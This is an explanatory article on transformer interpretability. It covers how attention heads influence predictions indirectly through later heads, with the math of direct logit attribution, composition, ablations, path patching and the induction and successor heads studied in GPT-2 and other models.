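# Attention heads that matter mainly through their effect on later heads

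## How can an attention head matter if it adds almost nothing to the output?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It predicts the next piece of a text and relies heavily on attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text to another. For any single prediction, a researcher can calculate how much each head directly added to the score of each candidate for the next word. Some heads add almost nothing, yet disabling them and running the model again makes the prediction much worse. These heads matter because later heads take their results as input, which can change where the later heads attend or what they copy.

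The best-studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. After the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. Only a few heads, all in the last three layers, have a large direct effect on the scores of the two names. Others act indirectly, through later heads. For example, four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 change where those few late heads attend.

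### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of several hundred numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The model's layers then update the vector at each position in the text. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP, a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time.

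Attention heads and MLPs add to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. This running vector is the residual stream, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier components have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. A component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by one of its weight matrices, and "writes" when it adds its result back. That result stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

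After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. To predict the token that follows position $n$, the model uses only the vector at position $n$.

Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits split into one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the split out in full; with $h(x)_n$ for a head's output at the last position and $m(x)_n$ for an MLP's, it is

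$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(x_n^{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x)_n + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m(x)_n\Big).$$

The final normalisation complicates this split slightly, because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, hold that number at its value from the actual run, which makes the split exact. A head's own term, $W_U\,h(x)_n$, is its direct logit attribution. To compare two candidates, using the difference between their rows in place of $W_U$ gives the head's contribution to the logit difference, here the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this form, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

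The terms add up exactly to the logits, but ranking the heads by the size of their terms can miss heads that matter, because the terms aren't independent. The model computes a late head's term from a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the early heads, so removing an early head whose own term is zero may change the late head's term a great deal. McGrath and colleagues point out that every change in the logits ultimately arrives through some component's direct effect, but that component may not be the one the researcher removed.

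### The two parts of a head

How an earlier output gets into a later head depends on what a head computes. Elhage and colleagues separate this into two parts.

One part settles where the head attends. From the residual stream $x_i$ at the current position the head computes a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and from each position $j$ a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of the two is the attention score,

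$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{T} k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K,$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, often 64 or 128. A softmax over all positions up to and including $i$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. Later positions get no weight at all, because the model may not look ahead. A score comes out high when some feature in the query lines up with a matching feature in the key, a fact that *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) exploits to break this space of queries and keys into interpretable pieces. This half of the head is the QK circuit.

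The other part settles what the head writes. The head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ at each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, transforms the vector at each position separately, and the attention weights $A_{ij}$ mix the results across positions. So a head whose $W_{OV}$ copies whatever it attends to can help or hurt a prediction, depending entirely on its attention pattern.

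Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that illustrates the division. We run the model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns fixed. If the model is made only of attention heads, and we ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity is in how it computes its attention patterns.

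### Three ways for one head to feed another

An earlier head's output can enter a later head through any of the later head's three input matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition.

Write the residual stream at each position as $x = b + o$, where $o$ is what the earlier head wrote there and $b$ is everything else. Leaving normalisation aside, the later head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes (apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$)

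$$b_i^{T}W_{QK}b_j \;+\; o_i^{T}W_{QK}b_j \;+\; b_i^{T}W_{QK}o_j \;+\; o_i^{T}W_{QK}o_j.$$

The second term is Q-composition, in which the earlier head's output at the attending position changes what the later head matches against. The third is K-composition, in which the earlier head's output at a position that might receive attention makes that position a better or worse match. The fourth term involves both kinds of composition. In all three cases, the earlier head changes where the later head attends but doesn't change the later head's OV circuit.

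As an invented example, suppose a late head copies names. It adds 5 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" if it attends only to "Mary", and subtracts 5 if it attends only to "John". When the two names have equal scores, it attends half to each and adds nothing. Now suppose an earlier head writes a vector that enters the late head's query and lowers the score for "John" by 2. The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$ and "John" 0.12, so the late head adds $5 \times (0.88 - 0.12) = 3.8$. The earlier head's vector may have no component along the direction in which $W_U$ separates the two names. Direct logit attribution will then credit all 3.8 to the late head, even though deleting the earlier head would remove that contribution.

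V-composition works differently. The later head attends where it would have attended anyway, but the content it picks up there includes what the earlier head left. Call the earlier head 1 and the later one 2. Head 1 wrote $\sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk} W^{(1)}_{OV} x_k$ at position $j$, and putting this into the formula for head 2 gives

$$\sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, W^{(2)}_{OV} \sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_k \;=\; \sum_k \big(A^{(2)}A^{(1)}\big)_{ik}\; W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}\; x_k.$$

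The right-hand side has the form of a single head, with attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ and output-value matrix $W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads always attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues report that heads attending one token back are common but that they saw none attending two back, possibly because virtual heads already do this. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a product like this because they act through the later head's softmax.

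GPT-2 small has 144 real heads and 9,504 two-head virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers, before counting chains of three or more. How much virtual heads matter has to be measured. In one two-layer, attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns, removed every path that ran through two heads in succession, and found that the loss barely changed. This is evidence that V-composition matters little in that model, but it didn't test Q- or K-composition, because the frozen patterns already contained their effects. The result also doesn't carry over to deeper models, where they expected virtual heads to matter more. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads get most of what they pass on through V-composition.

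### Two reasons for a zero

A head can have no direct effect on a prediction for either of two reasons, and how much a researcher can learn from a zero depends on which reason applies.

One reason is that the head may write at a position before the last one. The logits for the next token depend only on the residual stream at the last position, and attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. MLPs, normalisation and the unembedding all work within a single position. Anything a head writes at an earlier position can therefore reach the prediction only through at least one later head, so its direct effect is exactly zero. This is a structural zero, meaning that it follows from the transformer's design whatever the weights are, so it isn't evidence that the head does nothing.

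Every head runs at every position, though, so a structural zero applies only to a head at a particular position in the text. Wang and colleagues therefore define the parts of their circuit as pairs of a head and a token position. A previous-token head, for example, attends to the token just before the current one and writes information about it. At the last position, it can affect the logits directly like any other head. But a later copying head, called an induction head, may rely on what the previous-token head wrote twenty tokens earlier, and a direct logit attribution taken at the last position doesn't include that output. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooks K-composition here would "totally misunderstand" what the previous-token head is for.

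Position also restricts which kind of composition is available. When a later head carries information from position $j$ to the last position, it builds its keys and values at $j$ and its query at the last position. A head that wrote at $j$ can therefore enter through the keys or the values. To enter through the query, a head must have written at the last position itself. The GPT-2 small circuit follows this pattern:

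| Earlier head | Where it writes | Later head that reads it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token after the first "John" | Induction head | Keys |
| Duplicate-token head | The second "John" | S-inhibition head | Values |
| S-inhibition head | The last position | Name mover head | Queries |

The first two rows are structural zeros. The third, for S-inhibition heads, is an empirical zero, meaning that researchers had to measure it and it could have come out otherwise. These heads write into the same vector that the unembedding multiplies, so the architecture allows them to raise the logit for "Mary" or lower the one for "John" directly, but they hardly do so.

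Wang and colleagues measured this with path patching. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only along routes that bypass all other heads. Swapping heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) cut the logit difference sharply. Swapping 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, because those two heads normally lower the right name's logit. The four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, were not among the heads with a large effect. Since the permitted routes included the MLPs, the S-inhibition heads also have little influence on the answer through the MLPs alone, which a small direct logit attribution would not show.

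A head can write at the last position and barely change the logits if its output lies mostly in dimensions that the unembedding doesn't use. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with large residual streams, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. A vector largely outside that fraction has little effect when the model multiplies by $W_U$, but a later head's $W_Q$ can still pick it up. A head can also change the logits without changing the logit difference, by raising both names by the same amount. The logit difference compares only those two tokens, so a head that scores near zero on it may still be promoting names in general over verbs.

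Near-zero direct effects also occur in models other than GPT-2 small and on prompts other than the sentences about Mary and John. McGrath and colleagues ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and replaced the output of one layer at a time at the last position. Replacing early layers had a large total effect on the answer but almost no direct effect. Because they replaced whole layers, their result doesn't show which heads were responsible, or how much of the influence passed through later heads and how much through MLPs.

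## How are a head's direct and total effects measured?

To find out whether a head acts through later heads, researchers change its output and measure the prediction twice, once with the later heads held fixed and once with them responding to the change. If the prediction gets worse only when the later heads can respond, the head works through them. Methods differ in what they replace the head's output with and which parts of the model they recompute.

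We can follow one invented example through all of them. An induction head at the last position can attend to ten positions, and one of these holds the token that should come next. The head gives that position a score of 4 and the other nine a score of 0, so its attention to the right position is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 9} = 0.858.$$

The induction head adds 5 times this attention weight to the logit of the correct token, or 4.29. The score of 4 depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. That head records at the correct position which token came just before, and the induction head's keys are computed from this record. Without the previous-token head, all ten positions score 0, attention to the correct one drops to 0.1, and the induction head adds only 0.5.

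### Direct logit attribution

The full formula for direct logit attribution includes the final normalisation. McGrath and colleagues studied a model that uses RMSNorm, a normalisation that divides a vector by its root mean square $\sigma$ and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. If $z_n$ is the final residual stream vector at the last position, $d$ its length and $G$ the diagonal matrix of learned factors, the attribution of a head with output $h(x)_n$ is

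$$\frac{1}{\sigma(z_n)}\,W_U\,G\,h(x)_n, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}.$$

Researchers hold $\sigma(z_n)$ at its value from the intact run because deleting a head can otherwise change a logit through the divisor alone. Suppose the other components contribute 30 to a logit before the division and $\sigma$ is 10, so the logit is 3. Deleting a head with a large output that contributes nothing to this logit might lower $\sigma$ to 8, which would raise the logit to 3.75. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean, but that step is linear, so holding the divisor fixed works there too.

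McGrath and colleagues also subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit difference between two tokens doesn't need this correction.

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its score can also be split by the positions it attended to. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this split to show which earlier tokens a head used when it raised or lowered a logit.

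In the example, direct logit attribution gives the induction head 4.29 and the previous-token head 0. One run of the model is enough to score every head this way, but the scores contain no information about which heads depend on which.

Olsson and colleagues ran into this limit with a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model. The head attends to the matching word in an earlier sentence in another language, as a translation head should, but it doesn't always raise the logit of the right translation. It scored 0.20 on their copying scale, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies text literally. They guessed that later layers process its output further. Testing this would require changing the head's output and running the model again.

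### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from causal inference. There, $\text{do}(Z = z')$ means that we override whatever value $Z$ would have had and set it to $z'$. Let $Z$ be a head's output, $z$ its value on some prompt and $z'$ a replacement. Let $M$ stand for all the other components, with values $m$ in the intact run, and let $Y$ be a logit or a logit difference. On the same prompt throughout,

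$$\text{Total effect} = Y\big(\text{do}(Z = z')\big) - Y,$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = Y\big(\text{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)\big) - Y,$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = Y\big(\text{do}(Z = z,\, M = \tilde m)\big) - Y.$$

A head's total effect is the change in the logits when the head is ablated and everything after it is recomputed. The direct effect is the change when the head is ablated but every other component keeps its original value, so the ablation can affect the logits only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the change when the head keeps its original output but the other components take the values $\tilde m$ they would have under the ablation.

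There are two ways to obtain $\tilde m$. McGrath and colleagues' formula takes it from a run on a different prompt, which would also bring in differences between the prompts that never pass through the head. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe a narrower procedure in *Successor Heads*. They replace the head's output, let the rest of the model respond, and at the very end subtract the replacement and add the original output back. This isolates the response of later components to this one change.

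In the example, the previous-token head has a direct effect of 0. Its indirect effect, measured with the narrower procedure, is −3.79, the same as its total effect. More generally, McGrath and colleagues expect components inside an important circuit to have large indirect effects and components at its end to have large direct ones. Direct effect is nearly the same as direct logit attribution. If the replacement $z'$ is zero, the direct effect is the attribution with its sign reversed. Otherwise, it is the attribution of the replacement minus that of the original.

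Total effects of different heads overlap, so we can't read them as shares of the logit. Deleting the induction head lowers the logit by 4.29 and deleting the previous-token head lowers it by 3.79, but the two heads together produced only 4.29.

A single head's direct and indirect effects need not add up to its total effect either. They do if $Y$ is a logit, $\sigma$ is fixed, $M$ includes the MLPs as well as the heads, and $\tilde m$ is the response to this head's change alone, because the logit is then a plain sum of outputs. Otherwise, the sum of the two effects can be far from the total effect.

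Suppose we count MLPs as part of the direct route. A neuron in an MLP might fire if it receives a signal either straight from an early head or from a later head that depends on the early one. Cutting either route alone leaves the neuron firing, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. Ablating the early head cuts both routes, and the neuron stops firing. Olsson and colleagues raise a similar possibility, an MLP mechanism that relies on two heads but works reasonably well with one.

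The direct and indirect effects also don't add up to the total effect when the outcome is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. For example, suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the correct one leads by 4 logits, of which a head supplies 2 directly and 2 through later heads. The loss is 0.02 in the intact model, 0.13 if either part is removed and 0.69 if both are. Removing both parts therefore raises the loss by 0.67, although the increases from removing each part alone are 0.11 and sum to only 0.22.

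The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. This happens in self-repair, where later components compensate for part of what the ablation removed, and it can make an important head's total effect look small.

### What to put in place of the head's output

All three effects depend on the replacement value $z'$. The simplest choice is zero ablation, which deletes the head's output. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can disturb them even if the head carried no useful information about this prompt. Olsson and colleagues describe how this could happen in an MLP, where the ablation shifts the neurons' inputs and stops the neurons from working properly, even though the head had no meaningful part in what they did. Wang and colleagues also found that zero ablation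 gave noisy results in practice.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are used. In the sentences about Mary and John, one name always appears twice. Averaging over such sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged only within each sentence template, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another.

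Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. The replacement is a vector the head actually produces, which an average may not be. But any one prompt brings its own information. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements for whole layers from 15 other prompts. The replaced layer's direct effect on the predicted token averaged close to zero, as they wanted, but varied substantially between replacements. They concluded that the method needs a fairly large sample.

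In the example, deleting the previous-token head's output has an effect of 3.79. Mean ablation has the same effect if the head's average output adds the same amount to all ten scores, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But an output taken from another prompt might mark a wrong position as the match and give it a score of 4. Attention to the right position would then drop to 0.016, and the effect would rise to 4.21. The extra 0.42 comes from the false information in the replacement.

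Ablations also take far more computation than direct logit attribution, since each head needs its own run. Olsson and colleagues estimate that ablating every head in a model with $N$ parameters takes computation proportional to $N^{1.33}$, because larger models have more heads and need more computation per run. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations but did not ablate every head in their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

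### Holding the attention patterns fixed

A full ablation of a head can change both where later heads attend and what they copy, while a pattern-preserving ablation can change only what they copy. The pattern-preserving version adds an ablation to a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. An intact run saves the attention patterns, and a second run imposes them while replacing the head's output. Later heads still recompute their values in the second run, so what they copy can change.

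Imposing the saved patterns removes Q-composition and K-composition and leaves V-composition in place. For the previous-token head in the example, the results are:

| What we do to the previous-token head | Attention to the right position | Correct logit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.858 | 4.29 | – |
| Change it, with all other components fixed (direct effect) | 0.858 | 4.29 | 0 |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | 0.858 | 4.29 | 0 |
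| Full ablation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.79 |

The full ablation costs 3.79 more than the pattern-preserving one, so this head's whole effect runs through the induction head's attention pattern.

The result changes if the earlier head plays no part in the matching and only supplies the content that the later head copies. Ablating the earlier head then leaves the later head's attention at 0.858, but the later head has nothing useful to copy. Both ablations worsen performance by 4.29, so the difference between them is zero.

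A model without MLPs is linear once its attention patterns are fixed. Olsson and colleagues note that a pattern-preserving ablation in such a model subtracts from the logits exactly the terms that contain the ablated head, which are its direct term and the terms for every virtual head it belongs to. This no longer holds in models with MLPs, because MLPs are nonlinear. In those models, some of the ablation's effect may come from an MLP that processes the head's output rather than from V-composition.

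The difference between the two ablations doesn't separate queries from keys, and it combines the changes in all later heads' attention patterns. It can also miss a change in attention entirely. Suppose the earlier head supplied both the match and the content. Once the content is gone, it doesn't matter where the later head attends, so both ablations reduce performance by 4.29. The difference is then zero, even though losing the match alone would reduce performance by 3.79.

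Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) used this kind of ablation in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* to study how well a model's word predictions explain how long people take to read each word. During training, the predictions first get better at this, then often get worse from an early point. Induction heads and heads that follow grammatical structure both form around that time, so Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether these heads cause the decline. They set one head's attention weights to zero, kept the original attention of all other heads, and checked whether the fit to reading times improved.

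Aoyama and Wilcox ran this test on five models at five stages of training. The correlations between a head's specialisation and the effect of removing it were inconsistent, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They concluded that the evidence did not support attributing the worse fit to specific heads. But they held the other heads' attention fixed, so the test would have missed any worsening of the fit that a head caused by changing where later heads attend.

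### Path patching

Path patching tests the connection between one head and a particular later component. We choose a sender, which is an attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the queries, the keys or the values of a later head, or it can be the final residual stream vector just before the last normalisation. We also need an original prompt and a counterpart without the information of interest, such as the sentences with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues' algorithm has four forward passes:

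1. **Pass A.** Run the model on the counterpart and save all activations.
2. **Pass B.** Run the model on the original prompt and save all activations.
3. **Pass C.** Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from pass A and freeze every other head at its output from pass B, but recompute the MLPs and the layer normalisations. Save the values that the receivers would take.
4. **Pass D.** Run the original prompt once more with the receivers set to the values saved in pass C. Recompute everything else and read off the logit difference.

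The drop in the logit difference from a normal run to pass D measures how much the connection matters. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts for each test.

Freezing the other heads in pass C blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. For example, if an early head influences a name mover head only through an S-inhibition head, path patching from the early head to the name mover's queries gives an effect of zero. Pass D recomputes all components after the receiver, so the result covers everything that follows from the receiver's change, including any compensation by later heads.

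Suppose the counterpart prompt in the example has no earlier match for the current token. Path patching from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys then worsens the prediction by 3.79, while patching to its queries, its values or the final residual stream has no effect. These results identify the route as K-composition, which comparing full and pattern-preserving ablation couldn't do.

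When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures a direct effect, but in a wider sense than McGrath and colleagues use. Pass C recomputes the MLPs, so routes through them count as direct, whereas McGrath and colleagues hold the MLPs fixed. If a head's output affects the logits only after an MLP transforms it, its direct effect is zero by their definition but may be large under path patching. Path patching also recomputes the final normalisation, so it includes the rescaling that direct logit attribution leaves out.

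The wider definition is useful for studying how heads influence one another, because any effect left over must pass through another head. Its drawback is that path patching doesn't show what the MLPs do along the way. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the names task after they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first together. The later MLPs therefore matter as a group, but the experiment doesn't show which connections between heads rely on them.

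Path patching also leaves out influences between receivers. If the receivers are the queries of several heads in different layers, pass D sets all of those queries to saved values, so a change in an earlier receiver can't alter a later one. In some experiments on the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues considered these interactions too important to ignore, so they used ordinary activation patching. They replaced the outputs of the whole group of heads and recomputed everything afterwards.

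### Successor heads, which act mostly directly

Successor heads turn a member of an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

They identify these heads from the model's weights, without any ablation. For a token $t$ they compute

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0\big(W_E(t)\big),$$

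where $W_E(t)$ is the token's embedding and $\text{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP. This is the effect on the logits if the head attends only to that token and the model unembeds the result directly. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" comes out higher than any other day. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens in eight groups, among them numbers, months, days and letters. The same calculation would be little help in finding a previous-token head that only feeds an induction head, because it skips the induction head.

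To see what such a head does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and studied head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B. They found the places where ablating the head raised the loss and added up the increases. Then they calculated how much of the sum came from places where the next token was the successor of one the head attended to. They repeated this for each kind of effect and for two kinds of ablation:

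| Effect | Share from succession, mean ablation | Share from succession, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Mean and resample ablation give similar results here. Each percentage is a share of the loss that the head saves, and each row has its own total, so the direct and indirect shares need not add up to the share for the total effect. An indirect share of 6.5% could still be a large effect, because the total for that row could be large.

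Succession makes up a large share of the head's direct effect and a small share of its indirect effect through later components. Under mean ablation, copying (9%) and cases where the next token comes later in a series without being the immediate successor (12%) account for more of the indirect effect than succession does. Gould and colleagues take this as some evidence that downstream effects are not very important for succession, which seems fair. They also argue that the direct effect is the largest of the three, but to support that they would need to compare the sizes of the effects.

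The main text of *Successor Heads* defines the direct effect using the procedure that its appendix gives for the indirect effect. The main result of 38.2% probably does measure the direct effect, because it is close to the appendix's 33% for direct resample ablation and far from either indirect figure.

Gould and colleagues measured heads' direct effects on 64 prompts in which the next token continues a numbered list, such as "7" after an item numbered 6. They removed each head's direct effect in turn and recorded how far the logit of the correct token fell. Removing head 12.0's direct effect caused the largest fall on all 64 prompts.

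## How does a previous-token head act through an induction head?

A previous-token head in an induction circuit acts through another head, unlike a successor head. It records at each position which token came just before, and an induction head in a later layer uses these records to determine where it attends. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the two heads raise the score of B, completing the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the standard account.

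### Completing "Dursley"

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of a text that mentions "Mr. Dursley" early on and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so A is "urs", B is "ley", and the model should predict "ley" next.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at the first "ley" attends to the "urs" before it and writes a vector that stands for "urs". The residual stream at this position now contains "ley", from the embedding, and also "urs", in other dimensions.
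2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a key at every position. Its key matrix picks up what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the first "ley" represents "urs".
3. At the second "urs", the induction head computes its query from the current token. The query lines up with the key at the first "ley", and the head attends there.
4. The induction head takes its value at that position from the embedding of "ley". Its OV circuit copies, so it raises the logit of "ley".

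Olsson and colleagues point out that the attended token's own identity affects what the induction head copies, but not where it attends.

The previous-token head records the preceding token at every position, even though many of these tokens never appear again. When the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

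A single layer can't do this, because a first-layer head computes its attention score from the vectors at two positions, and each vector holds only a token and perhaps its position. Suppose "ley" occurs once after "urs" and once after "Hen". A first-layer head at a later "urs" gives both occurrences of "ley" the same score, apart from any effect of position, because neither vector contains the preceding token. Another head has to add information about that token first. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the induction head must be in a later layer than the head that adds it.

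One-layer models copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from a word fragment such as "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This works because the weights already associate "R" with " Ralph". Induction does not depend on such an association, and the induction heads in the two-layer model also worked on random tokens repeated three times.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by this behaviour. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. The definition doesn't require a previous-token head, so researchers need separate evidence for what an induction head depends on.

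### The matching term

The induction head's attention score splits into terms, one of which contains the previous-token head's contribution to the match. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. Its embedding is $W_E t_i$. Ignoring normalisation and positions, the residual stream after the first layer is

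$$x_i = W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{k \le i} A^h_{ik}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_k.$$

The second-layer head's score is $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Multiplying this out gives one term for each combination of routes into the query and the key. Induction needs the term that combines the current token's embedding, on the query side, with the previous-token head's output, on the key side. If that head attends entirely to position $j-1$, the term is

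$$t_i^T\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, W_E.$$

The matrix $W$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives it 2.5 billion entries. The term picks out the entry in the row of the current token and the column of the token before position $j$. For induction, the entries whose row and column stand for the same token must be large.

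Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. The first factor gives the position that supplies the query-side information, and it is the identity here because that information comes from the current position. The second factor does the same for the key side, where the previous-token head has moved the information forward by one position. The third gives the match between the two tokens. In a first-layer head, the first two factors are always the identity.

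An induction head can also match on more than one token. A term of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$ compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the attended one. In the example, this compares the two occurrences of " D". If each matching token adds 4 to the score, a position with two matches scores 8 and gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times as much attention as a position with one. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends slightly further back, presumably to build such a term.

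### Reading the connection from the weights

To find heads that work together, Elhage and colleagues calculated how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, their score for K-composition is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the score for V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ in its place.

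The score is zero if the later head reads from none of the dimensions that the earlier head writes to, and it can't exceed 1. In the simplest case, where one head writes in a single direction and the other reads from a single direction, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the overlap expected by chance.

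Their original diagram showed substantial K-composition between several induction heads and a single first-layer head, and almost no other composition. That first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

The diagram contained an error, which coauthor Chris Olah explains in a published correction. The product in the numerator is $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, where the first two matrices come from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. To save computation, the software moved a factor from one end of the product to the other, giving, for example, $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$. This preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm.

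The wrong product is especially large for induction because it measures how closely the information that the previous-token head moves matches the kind that the induction head uses in its query. It therefore hid other composition. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the claim that this model has only one important source of composition no longer holds.

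A composition score also doesn't measure what the later head does with the information. The induction head could use it to avoid matching tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the eigenvalues of $W$. If $Wv = \lambda v$ for some real combination of tokens $v$, then $v^T W v = \lambda\, v^T v$, so a positive $\lambda$ means that the combination matches itself. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues of $W$ were overwhelmingly positive, which fits a head that matches identical tokens. The eigenvalues of the matrix that maps an attended token to its effect on the logits were also overwhelmingly positive, which fits a head that copies.

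Elhage and colleagues considered whether this argument was circular, since they had selected these heads by their K-composition. They replied that large K-composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. That reply still holds despite the software error, because K-composition is measured with a norm, which contains no information about sign whichever order the matrices are multiplied in.

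Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of matching. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but its first diagonal entry is negative, so in a vocabulary of two tokens the first would count against itself. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the eigenvalues as strong evidence only.

Olsson and colleagues compared weights with behaviour in their small models. For each later head, they combined the $W$ matrices of all earlier heads, emphasising those that attend more to the previous token, and took the trace of the result. They then measured the later head's attention on 25 random tokens repeated four times. Heads with a larger trace tended to attend more to the tokens that induction would pick out.

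Composition scores compare heads in pairs, so many weak cases of V-composition could go unnoticed and still add up. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested them all together, in the experiment that found virtual attention heads to matter little in this two-layer model. They saved every attention pattern from a normal run and imposed those patterns in three more runs:

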